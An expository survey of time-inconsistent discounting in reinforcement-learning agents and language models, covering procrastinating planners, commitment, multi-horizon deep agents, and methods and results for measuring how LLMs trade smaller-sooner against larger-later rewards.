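At every step, the agent can collect a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move along a path that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, always taking the 4 yields 792, while always following the path yields 33,000.

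The agent chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of possible action sequences and concentrates on those that look best so far. Its plan is the best sequence it finds, up to ten steps long. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

Exponential discounting produced no inconsistent actions at any γ from 0.1 to 1. Power discounting, which gives a reward at time t on the agent's clock a weight of t^(−1.01) no matter when the agent decides, also produced none. The power agent took the reward of 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated between it and the path, and finally followed only the path, but the test detected no departures from its plan.

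For hyperbolic discounting, the researchers tried eleven values of κ (their symbol for k) between 1.0 and 3.0. Only κ = 1.8 produced inconsistent actions, and with that value all 200 actions were inconsistent. At every step, the agent planned to take the 4 once more and then set off for the 1,000, so it never left.

The printed formula does produce this behavior, but not at κ = 1.8. It is the usual hyperbola, with the present step undiscounted. If the agent leaves now, the 1,000 is five steps ahead. If it waits one step, it gets 4 immediately and the 1,000 is six steps ahead. Ignoring the few 4s it could collect after the 1,000, the values are

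leaving now = 1000/(1 + 5κ)

waiting one step = 4 + 1000/(1 + 6κ).

| κ | Leaving now | Waiting one step | Waiting two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 100 | 88.7 | 79.0 |
| 5 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 18.4 |

Leaving now and waiting one step are equally good near κ = 8. Above that, the agent waits, and because it faces the same choice at the next step, it waits forever. This also requires the agent to be naive about its future choices. At κ = 10, waiting two steps is worse than leaving now, so an agent that foresaw a second delay would leave at once.

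By this formula, none of the eleven settings should have produced procrastination. The reported effect of κ is also in the wrong direction, since the planner took the 4s at low κ and followed the path at high κ, although a higher κ means steeper discounting. The paper gives two different plans for κ = 1.8, one of which takes the 4 at all ten steps. The formula rules out that plan at any κ, because waiting one step and then following the path is always better.

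Errors in the search may explain part of the mismatch. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.4, following the path is worth 10.2 and taking the reward of 4 six times is worth 6.6, yet the planner took the 4s, so it seems to have undervalued distant rewards. But that error wouldn't make a steeper discounter more patient. The power agent's first 100 steps don't fit its formula either, since at the first step the path is worth about 164 and six 4s are worth less than 10.

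The reported parameter values are therefore unreliable, but the qualitative result holds. A naive hyperbolic planner can postpone a large reward forever while always planning to collect it on the next attempt. A test can easily miss this behavior. With κ = 5, the agent still discounts hyperbolically, but it leaves immediately and so never reverses a plan.

### Agents that learn to commit

The best evidence from an agent that learned its values is about commitment. As described earlier, the averaged agent in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* preferred 10 units after 1 step to 50 units after 50 steps, but when the choice was still 100 steps away, it preferred to commit to the 50 units.

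The agent chose each option with a probability proportional to its value, so it usually followed these preferences but not always. It took the 10 units about 84% of the time and committed about 70% of the time. The environment was a small, hand-built set of states, and the agent used temporal-difference learning, without a model of the environment.

The researchers also varied the size of the smaller reward. Over a range of sizes, the averaged agent usually took the smaller reward when it could, but usually avoided the choice from a distance. In the three single-learner models that couldn't commit, including Alexander and Brown's, both preferences switched at exactly the same reward size.

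How early the offer must come depends on the agent's discount rate. Suppose that the choice is still C steps away. Under the exact hyperbolic formula, the agent favors commitment when

50/(1 + k(C + 50)) > 10/(1 + k(C + 1)),

which simplifies to C > 11.25 − 1/k. With k = 1, this is the notice of about ten steps mentioned earlier. With k = 0.15, the agent needs fewer than five. So if the offer comes five steps ahead, a moderately impatient agent will usually commit and a very impatient one usually won't.

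With 100 steps' notice, by contrast, a more impatient agent is more likely to commit. The formula gives odds of committing of about 1.6 to 1 at k = 0.1 and 2.4 to 1 at k = 1. A more impatient agent is more likely to take the 10 units if it reaches the choice, so removing the choice makes more difference to what it gets. A tester therefore can't rank agents by patience from how often they commit without accounting for how much notice they had.

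Some animal evidence supports the effect of notice. In a 1972 experiment by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, pigeons committed more often when the offer to commit came longer before the choice. The hyperbolic formula reproduces this pattern, but pigeons could show it without averaging exponential learners.

Alexander and Brown later disputed the claim that their model can't commit. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) report in *Discounting of reward sequences* that, in unpublished simulations, the model does commit after a small change, which scales its discounting by the remaining reward instead of the total reward available on a trial.

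A calculation shows how such a change could work. Under their rule, each step of delay adds k/R to 1/V, where V is the value and R is the reward used for scaling. If k = 1 and the agent will take the 10 units when it reaches the choice, then before the 100-step delay is counted, the route with the choice has a value of 5 and the committed route has a value of 0.98. The corresponding values of 1/V are 0.2 and 1.02. If both routes share one R, the delay adds the same amount to each 1/V, and the route with the choice stays ahead. If R is 10 on the route with the choice and 50 on the committed route, the delay adds 10 to 1/V on the first and 2 on the second. Their values fall to 0.098 and 0.33, so the agent commits.

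Without published simulations, it's hard to tell how well an agent would learn a separate R for each route.

Zarr and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model with human choices by asking 25 people to value sequences of three hypothetical $1,000 payments. Averaged exponential learners discount each payment separately, while in Alexander and Brown's model, nearby payments raise each other's value. Separate discounting generally fit the answers better, which favors the averaged learners as a model of people, at least for sequences of payments.

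### Donut shops and detours

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built planners whose paths on a map show naive or sophisticated behavior. The agent walks through a small grid of streets with two donut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. It knows the map and plans its route without training.

The two planners use the same formula for the expected utility of an action:

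EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

Here U is the immediate utility of action a in state s, d is the delay before the planner would take a, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The planners differ in how they predict a′. The naive planner predicts the choice it would make at delay d + 1, as if its later self will still measure every delay from today. The sophisticated planner predicts the choice it would make at delay 0, which is how its later self will choose.

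A simplified example shows the effect. Let k = 1, and let a donut be worth 10 and a meal at the café 19.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the farther donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 2.00 | – |
| Farther donut shop | 5 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Café, passing the farther donut shop | 7 | 2.38 | 4.75 |
| Café, by a detour | 8 | 2.11 | – |

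The naive agent sets off on the short route to the café. When it is one step from the farther donut shop, it values the donut more than the café, so it stops there, although this was its worst option at the start. The sophisticated agent predicts this and takes the detour to the café. If there were no detour, it would go straight to the nearer donut shop, because it wouldn't expect to get past the farther one.

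Evans and colleagues describe the same behavior in their planners. They add that if the café is valuable enough, the sophisticated agent correctly predicts that it can walk past the donuts, so it takes the short route. Because they programmed how each planner forecasts its later choices, the paths illustrate the theory but aren't evidence that trained agents behave this way.

The main question was what an observer can infer from such paths. The detour is a form of commitment, since the agent walks further to avoid a choice. But an agent choosing partly at random might take the same route, and so might one heading for the noodle shop without knowing it had closed. In another example, the agent went to a donut shop in two episodes and to the café in one. An inference program that allowed for time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while one that did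 not allow for it inferred a preference for donuts.

People make similar inferences. In one experiment, 120 participants who had already seen the agent choose the café twice rated explanations for its path. They gave the highest rating to giving in to temptation for the naive path and to avoiding temptation for the detour. The paths would have been more ambiguous without the earlier choices.

A planner can choose donuts today and healthy food for tomorrow without discounting hyperbolically. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a decision-maker with an automatic system 1 and a deliberate system 2, which discount exponentially at different rates, γ₁ and γ₂. System 1 values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 makes the choice, but overriding system 1 carries a penalty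 of ψ times the value that system 1 loses.

For a snack now, the donut is worth −1 and kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the decision-maker chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2. For a snack tomorrow, the donut is worth −γ₂ and kale is worth γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the limit rises to 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.9, the limit is 3.6, so a decision-maker with ψ = 3 eats a donut today but orders kale for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich calculates full plans for this model in known environments, with two versions of system 1. If system 1 correctly predicts later actions, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of two exponentially discounted values, so it can reverse its preferences in the same way as a pair of averaged learners.

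If system 1 instead assumes that the agent will take system 1's preferred actions from tomorrow on, the whole agent is equivalent to an ordinary exponential discounter with a modified reward. It never breaks a plan, but it may still order kale in advance because the penalty for overriding system 1 is smaller when the donut is a day away. This makes commitment a weaker test of preference reversal, since an agent that is worse off when tempted may give up some reward to avoid temptation even if its preferences never reverse.

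### Deep agents

Researchers have mostly judged hyperbolic deep learning agents by how accurately they estimate value or by their scores. Fedus and colleagues used both measures for their agent, which averages Q-values learned at many discount rates.

The accuracy test used Pathworld, a simple environment in which the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i. The agent may die on the way. The death rate is constant within an episode but varies between episodes, and the agent can't observe it. With the distribution of death rates used in the test, the expected reward from path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²), so hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 gives the correct value.

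The trained hyperbolic agent's values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent. Most of this advantage came from matching the discount function to the risk. The hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.493 with k = 0.1 and to 0.814 with k = 0.025. When the researchers drew the death rate from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and the best exponential agent's was 0.266. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 also chose the best path in the original test, though it valued the paths less accurately.

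The researchers added the same method to Rainbow, a deep Q-learning agent that combines several earlier improvements, and tested it on Atari games. With three training runs per game, the hyperbolic version beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 games. A version that learned values at many discount rates but chose its actions using only one did nearly as well, so the gain came largely from learning values over many horizons as an extra task. The extra predictions probably give the shared network a more useful representation of the game.

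The extra task also helped C51, a simpler agent, on 9 of 10 games. It worked less well with prioritized replay, a method that trains an agent more often on experiences it predicted badly. Adding prioritized replay to an agent with the extra task lowered its scores on 4 of 10 games.

None of these scores measures whether the agent reversed its preferences, because an agent could score well or badly whether or not it kept to its plans during the game.

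*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) comes closer, because it compares agents that restart their discount curve with agents that don't. The paper modifies an agent that combines exponential learners so that, as the episode goes on, it shifts weight from the impatient learners to the patient ones. The modified agent therefore keeps discounting from the start of the episode.

For example, the earlier agent that averaged learners with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 always takes 100 now over 130 one step later if it restarts its discount curve at each step. Under the new method, the γ = 0.9 learner has 99.7% of the weight after ten steps, so the agent values the 130 at about 117 and waits.

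Moghimi and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on 50 Atari games, for 40 million frames and three runs per game. The agent that kept its original discount curve scored higher on 39 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. It also did considerably better than an agent that could see the time but still restarted its curve, so seeing the time doesn't explain the result.

The researchers attribute the improvement to time consistency. But their agent also becomes more patient as the game goes on, which could raise scores in games that reward long-term play. It outscores an agent that is only given the current time, but that comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. The experiment also doesn't count how often the agents abandon their plans.

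The same paper also reports "preference reversals" in a simulated investment task, but it uses the term for a difference between two agents with different discount functions. An agent invests its wealth and can buy one goal for 100 halfway through and another for 150 at the end. When the later goal was worth twice as much as the earlier one, the hyperbolic agent was more likely than an exponential agent to achieve the earlier goal. Neither agent abandons its own plan, and an exponential agent with a lower γ might also favor the earlier goal.

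The agent in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) learns values at ten discount rates from 0.5 to 1 and stores them in tables instead of a deep network. A small network learns how much weight to give each rate in each state. The agent learned three gridworld tasks in sequence: collecting scattered rewards, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and reaching a large reward before it disappeared, then collecting smaller ones.

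Across ten runs, the agent's total reward per episode stayed between 36 and 40 after it had adapted to each task, close to that of the best agents with a single discount rate. In the third task, it learned to reach the large reward in every run, though in five runs it gave most weight to discount rates that had performed worse on their own. State-dependent weights could easily cause reversals, because the agent may become less patient as it approaches a small reward. Samiei and colleagues measured rewards and learned weights but did not measure whether this happened.

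As of 2026, no published study seems to have counted preference reversals in a trained deep RL agent. The evidence for reversals comes from small or hand-built settings, often with planners that already know how their environment works.

A small change to Pathworld would test for preference reversals. The test would keep only the fourth path, which gives a reward of 4 after 16 steps, and the eighth, which gives 8 after 64. At the fork, a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 values them at 2.22 and 1.90, so it takes the shorter one. If a shared corridor of 60 steps leads to the fork, the values at the corridor's entrance are 0.83 and 1.11, so the agent prefers the longer path there. The tester could train the agent to choose at the entrance in some episodes and at the fork in others, then compare its choices. An averaged agent with the top rate of 0.99 discussed earlier would need a corridor of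 about 170 steps to show a reversal.

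## Measuring how a language model discounts delayed rewards

To measure how a language model discounts delayed rewards, researchers offer it many choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, find the amounts at which it switches, and fit a curve to those amounts. Between 2023 and 2026, some researchers who did this found models far less patient than people, while others found them several times more patient. One of the main reasons for the disagreement is that the researchers compared their models with different groups of people.

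### Choosing the questions

Researchers most often measure discounting with a grid of separate binary choices. They fix one reward, vary the size and delay of the other, and present each pair to the model in a new conversation. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered a choice between 1,000 tokens (a made-up currency) in one month and a larger number of tokens one to 36 months after that. They set the larger amounts using yearly interest rates from 5% to 200%, which gave 63 pairs. Since even the sooner reward was a month away, present bias could not explain a preference for it.

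A price list keeps one reward fixed and changes the other row by row. The indifference point lies between the two rows where the respondent's choice switches. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared 20 cents in four weeks with decreasing amounts paid sooner in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. A list is quicker than a grid, but a model that sees all the rows at once can easily produce a single switch, so separate questions are more likely to expose contradictions.

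The third instrument is a questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby, with 27 fixed choices between money today and more money within about six months. One item offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days. A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when

54 = 55/(1 + 117k),

so k = (55/54 − 1)/117, or about 0.00016 per day. Anyone who discounts more steeply than that takes the $54. At the other end of the scale, $31 today or $85 in a week gives (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25.

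The items cover nine such rates, with three items near each. A respondent's score is the k that fits the most answers, and the consistency measure is the share of answers that k fits. If someone takes the money today on every item with a rate up to 0.001 and waits on every item from 0.0025 up, the score is the geometric mean of those two rates, about 0.0016.

### Asking the model

The prompt has to state whose money it is. Goli and Singh told the model to assume it was a survey participant. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, told the model it had two monetary options and must choose one. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked it to choose on behalf of a user. A language model has no finances of its own, so in the first two cases it has to imagine somebody's circumstances, while in the third its task is closer to giving financial advice.

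Some models decline to choose, on the grounds that they have no preferences. Goli and Singh avoided this by adding to the conversation a reply in which the model appeared to agree to take part.

The tester then asks each question many times. If the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, is above zero, the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The share of answers that choose the later reward then shows how close the model is to indifference. When the true share is a half, 20 repeats give a standard error of about 11 percentage points and 100 repeats give 5. At a temperature of zero, Ross and colleagues got the same answer all ten times. In that case repeats add no information, and the tester can learn more only by varying the amounts.

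Half of the repeats should list the later reward first, because models often favor whichever option comes first. Changing the labels, for example from a and b to x and y, tests whether the model also favors particular labels.

Testers who average a model's choices over both orders of the options should also report how often its answer stays the same after the swap, because the average can hide a bias toward the option listed first. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, gave the same answer in both orders 92% of the time. When the prompt added a two-year deadline, this fell to 0%, because the model always picked the first option. Averaged over both orders,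 those answers give 50% later choices, which looks like indifference.

### Turning choices into a curve

At each delay, the share of later choices should rise as the later reward grows. A logistic function describes this rise:

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bm)),

where m is the later amount as a multiple of the sooner one. The share is a half when m = −a/b, which is the indifference point. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this method with $1,000 now against 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months.

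If the sooner reward is immediate, the reciprocal of the indifference point is the weight the model gives to a reward at that delay. A model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,250 in a year gives a reward one year away a weight of 0.8. The tester repeats this for every delay and fits a curve to the weights.

The delays must cover a wide range to reveal the curve's shape. An exponential curve and a hyperbola can both pass through 0.8 at one year. At six months they give 0.894 and 0.889, which are too close to distinguish when answers are noisy, but at five years they give 0.33 and 0.44.

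Fish and colleagues instead look for the single yearly interest rate that best explains all of a model's choices. At a continuously compounded rate r, a perfectly consistent chooser takes $100 now over anything less than 100e^(rT) dollars in T years, and waits for anything more. The share of choices in which it waits therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at that amount. The researchers find the rate whose jump lies closest to the model's actual shares, and the reliability score is one minus the average remaining gap. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5 instead of 0, because it would wait about half the time, and a share of 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1.

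A third method fits all the delays at once. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)),

where d is the extra delay and r is the bonus for waiting, as a share of the sooner amount. The model is indifferent along the line r = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂. For a hyperbolic discounter whose sooner option is immediate, the indifference line is r = kd, so the slope −b₁/b₂ is an estimate of k. If the slope is negative, the model asks for a smaller bonus when it has to wait longer, which is the opposite of discounting.

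Any of these methods will produce a number from almost any set of answers, so the tester also has to check that the model is weighing money against time. Fish and colleagues repeated their questions and stated which interest rate the user wanted the model to apply. The 15 models they checked chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. These models can evidently do the arithmetic when given the rate, but they may not do it without one.

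### Models from 2023 and 2024

Goli and Singh tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (the March 2023 version) and GPT-4 (June 2023), in 22 languages. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, which hardly changed as the interest rate rose from 5% to 200%. At the longest delay, that rise increases the later reward from 1,157 tokens to 27,000. GPT-3.5 responded to the amounts when both rewards arrived at the same time, so it seems to have ignored them only when the dates differed. No discount function describes these choices, because under any discount function a large enough reward is worth waiting for.

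GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but chose the later reward only 16% of the time. Goli and Singh fitted an exponential discounting model with a random error term. With English prompts and US dollars, they estimated a discount rate of 118.8% a year, which makes $100 in a year worth about $46 now. Earlier studies of people choosing between dollar amounts had found rates of 4% to 30%. When prompted to reason before choosing, GPT-4 took the later reward 34.5% of the time but was still less patient than people.

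Ross and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They offered nine models up to $1,000 now or $1,000 after a delay of between one month and fifty years, and asked each question 100 times. They first checked that each model always preferred some money to none and never valued a reward more for being further away. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 sometimes preferred $0 now to money later.

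All three models that passed discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment by Howard Rachlin and colleagues, whose design Ross and colleagues followed. A hyperbola explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's indifference points and 97% in GPT-4 Turbo's. For Gemini 1.0 Pro it explained only 57%, so a single k summarizes that model's choices poorly.

Mazeika and colleagues focused more on the shape of the discount curve than on its steepness. A hyperbola closely fitted the indifference points of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, but an exponential curve did not. As models got larger, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse. They excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend applies only to the rest.

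They infer from this trend that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But that depends on k as well as on the shape. A hyperbola with k = 0.2 per day leaves a reward a year away with about 1.4% of its value, while exponential discounting at 5% a year leaves it with 95%. (Whether a hyperbolic fit means that a model will reverse its preferences is a separate question, which requires paired choices with a front-end delay.)

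### Newer models

Fish and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the newest from November 2025. Each model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a later payment, with 240 different later offers repeated 20 times each. The best-fitting interest rates ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the rates for four of the models at each delay.

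| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |

At the one-year delay, where the offers ran from $101 to $120, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reliability score was 0.94. If its share of later choices rose linearly with the offer, that score would mean it went from never waiting at about $103.60 to always waiting at about $108.10. This is a fairly sharp switch, and the model was much more consistent than most of those Ross and colleagues had tested. Reliability generally rose with release date across the 16 models.

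Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's discount curve was hyperbolic, and its implied rate does fall as the delay gets longer, but it falls too quickly for a hyperbola. A hyperbola that gives 12.7% at one month would still give 12.0% at one year and 9.9% at five. A constant rate of 5.5%, plus a flat charge of 60 cents for having to wait at all, comes much closer, giving 12.6% at one month, 6.7% at six months, 6.1% at one year and 5.6% at five. The charge matters a lot at one month, when the interest on $100 is only 46 cents, and very little at five years, when the interest is $32.

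This is only suggestive because it uses two chosen numbers to fit four rates, but Fish and colleagues similarly propose that high rates at one month could come from an expected cost of switching to the later option. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reason was that, for most users, the inconvenience of waiting a month and keeping track of the payment would outweigh the extra $5.

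Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to four models and compared the scores with published human ones.

| Respondent | k per day | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |

The human controls were the comparison group in a study of heroin users. By this measure, all four models are much more patient than people, and their answers are nearly as consistent. A consistency of 93% means 25 of the 27 answers agree with the score.

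However, the questionnaire can't show whether a model's answers depend on the delay. Kirby's items pair large bonuses with short delays, so sorting them by percentage bonus puts them in the same order as sorting them by k. The items with k near 0.001 offer 11% to 14% extra, and those near 0.0025 offer 20% to 23%. A respondent that ignored the dates and waited for any bonus above 15% would get a k of 0.0016 with perfect consistency.

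This concern applies to the smaller Qwen model. Tak and colleagues varied the delay and the bonus separately, and found that Qwen3-4B's indifference line sloped the wrong way, meaning the model accepted less compensation for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B's line sloped the right way, though the model discounted only weakly over short delays. Most of the models they tested lacked the expected pattern, including several that reason before answering. They ran Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, while the scores in the table come from direct answers, so both results could be right, but a k of 0.0025 doesn't establish that the model discounts by delay.

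Rios-Sialer and colleagues also doubted the questionnaire scores and ran a second test on the two Qwen models. They kept each item's sooner amount and delay fixed, then searched up to 20 times the sooner amount for the later amount at which the model's answer flipped. Qwen3-4B's answer flipped on 26 of the 27 items, with a median k of 0.018, and Qwen3-8B's flipped on only 8, with a median k of 0.057. These medians are about 7 and 36 times the models' questionnaire scores.

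The medians need careful interpretation because they exclude every item without a flip point. They also depend on a search that repeatedly halves the range of amounts, which works only if the model always waits for amounts above some threshold and never for amounts below it. If the model's choice flips more than once as the amount increases, the search finds only one of the flips.

Some of the items without a flip point contain very odd choices. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing immediate needs and opportunities. That choice requires a k above 2.7 per day under the hyperbolic formula. Reasoning reduced the number of items with a flip point from 26 to 10 for this model, but raised it from 8 to 12 for Qwen3-8B.

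### Putting the results on one scale

The studies report their results in different units, which makes it hard to see how far apart the results are. They can be compared by converting each result to the amount a respondent would need in a year to give up $100 today. For a hyperbolic discounter with daily discount rate k, this is $100(1 + 365k). The longest delay in Kirby's items is about six months, so the one-year figures based on them extrapolate beyond the data.

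| Respondent | Test | Amount needed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People in earlier dollar studies | Comparison used by Goli and Singh | $104 to $130 |
| GPT-5 | Fish and colleagues, one-year offers | $105 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Fish and colleagues, one-year offers | $106 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | $158 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | $191 |
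| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Goli and Singh, US dollars | $219 |
| Human controls | Comparison used by Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $575 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rios-Sialer and colleagues, search for flip points | $757 |

At a score of 0.0016, a reward loses half its value in 625 days, compared with 77 days for the human controls, so the models look about eight times as patient. But at that score they would wait a year only for at least 58% more money, a return far above what savers normally earn or credit cards usually charge. Someone who chose $100 today over $150 in a year could instead have borrowed the $100 on a card, repaid it with interest from the $150, and kept the difference.

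The choice of human comparison group can by itself determine whether a model is judged more or less patient than people. GPT-4 needed $219 and Qwen3-4B needed $191, which is nearly the same level of patience. Goli and Singh compared GPT-4 with people who needed at most $130 and concluded that it was less patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with people who needed $575 and concluded that it was more patient.

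Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap between those two groups. Kirby's items involve sums of up to $85 over a few weeks or months, and people discount small amounts and short delays more steeply, as Thaler's respondents did. The same caution applies to Ross and colleagues' comparison, which used $1,000 and delays of up to fifty years. Giving people and models the same questions would remove this difference, and Mazyaki and colleagues compared their models with a human sample on such tasks.

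Even without a human comparison, the results for Claude models differ between the two tests. Kirby's items near 0.001 pay roughly 35% a year, and a score of 0.0016 means that Claude mostly turned them down. In Fish and colleagues' test, the six Claude models accepted rates of 5% to 11%. The tests may have used different versions of Claude, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because all six models, spanning more than a year, gave much lower rates than the questionnaire did.

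The two tests also differed in whose money was at stake. A model choosing for a user may treat the question as one about investment returns, while a model answering as a survey participant may write what a typical participant would say. Ross and colleagues found some support for this in choices between gambles, where GPT-4 behaved differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised such a person.

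Fish and colleagues also told the model to explain its choice, while the questionnaire scores came from direct answers. Reasoning made GPT-4 more patient but made Qwen3-4B cling to the immediate reward, so its effect can't be assumed for a new model. (The language of the prompt, an assigned persona and a stated deadline can also change the answers.)

The range of offers limits what a test can find. The largest one-year offer in Fish and colleagues' grid was $120. Both the GPT-4 of 2023 and Kirby's human controls would have refused every one-year offer, and the test would have shown only that they wanted more than 18% a year. The test therefore can't place the newer models and ordinary people on the same scale. The limited range doesn't explain the newer models' low rates, though, since their choices switched within it and each prompt showed only one offer.

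The choice of delays has a similar effect. If a model adds a fixed amount for waiting, however long the wait, as GPT-4o may do, a test with short delays will make it look impatient, and a test with long delays will make its discount rate look close to a bank's interest rate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied rate was 24.8% at one month and 9.0% at five years, so a study could report either figure depending on the delays it used. A single k or interest rate is useful only when reported with the delays and amounts used to measure it.

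Newer models also answer more consistently. Six of the nine models that Ross and colleagues tested failed basic checks, whereas nearly all of those in Fish and colleagues' study gave fairly consistent answers. But newer models have not become steadily more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's overall discount rate was 11.3%, about twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The very high rates from 2023 and 2024 describe models that developers have since replaced, so anyone who wants to know how patient a current model is has to measure that model.

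The right benchmark for a model's discount rate depends on how the model is used. If it stands in for people in a survey, the tester should compare it with people who answered the same questions. If it manages a user's money, the interest rate at which that user can save or borrow is a better standard than human impatience. By that standard, GPT-5's rate of 4.9% is unremarkable, but a model with a k of 0.0016 would turn down very good offers.

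## Testing a language model for reversals with paired questions

The most direct test for a preference reversal uses two questions. The tester offers a language model $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then adds the same front-end delay to both rewards and asks again. If the model chooses the $100 the first time and the $110 the second, its preference has reversed. Some models from 2023 and 2024 reversed every time, and others never did. Interpreting a switch is harder, because a model can switch for reasons unrelated to how it discounts.

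### Counting the switches

Two questions with two options each give four possible patterns.

| Without a front-end delay | With a front-end delay | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller-sooner | Smaller-sooner | Consistent |
| Larger-later | Larger-later | Consistent |
| Smaller-sooner | Larger-later | Preference reversal |
| Larger-later | Smaller-sooner | Opposite switch |

In the beta-delta model, an agent with β above 1 could make the opposite switch. *Temptation* (2024) calls this future bias and notes that some people may have it. In a language model, the opposite switch is more useful as a measure of noise. A model that answers at random shows each pattern a quarter of the time, so a reversal rate of 25% can be due to random answers alone.

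If the two answers are independent, the correction is to subtract the rate of opposite switches from the rate of reversals. Suppose the model waits with probability p when the smaller reward is immediate and with probability q when both rewards are delayed. It then reverses with probability (1 − p)q and makes the opposite switch with probability p(1 − q), and the difference is q − p. A model that waits 40% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second will reverse in 36% of pairs and make the opposite switch in 16%, so only 20 of the 36 percentage points reflect the front-end delay.

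A single switch is weak evidence of a reversal, even when the model gives reasons. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the persona of a heroin user and offered it $14 today or $280 in 19 days. The model wrote that it would prefer the $14 today, explained why, and then answered "LATER". On another item, it wrote in two runs that it would prefer $47 today, but answered "NOW" in one and "LATER" in the other. If those runs had been the two halves of a paired test, a tester could have counted a switch even though the model's stated preference never changed.

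### The textbook pair

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran the paired test with the example from Frederick and colleagues' review. In the first scenario, option A was $100 today and option B was $110 tomorrow. In the second, A was $100 in 30 days and B was $110 in 31 days. The researchers put both scenarios in each prompt and told the model to treat them as completely separate. The model gave its choice first, then gave a confidence level and a short explanation, and labeled its reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The researchers ran the prompt 100 times per model at a temperature of 0.5.

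| Model | Consistent | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

None of the 400 runs produced the opposite switch, so noise doesn't explain the reversals. But the 100 runs measure only how reliably a model answers one prompt, not what it would do with other amounts or delays.

GPT-4's consistency is harder to interpret than it looks, because the published scores don't distinguish always waiting from always taking the $100. An ordinary exponential discounter would wait both times. Taking the $100 both times would require a discount rate of about 10% a day, or just a habit of picking option A, which was always the smaller reward. In Goli and Singh's tests, GPT-4 took the sooner reward 84% of the time, so it may well have done so here. (A habit of picking A can't explain the other models' reversals,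 since they picked A in the first scenario and B in the second.)

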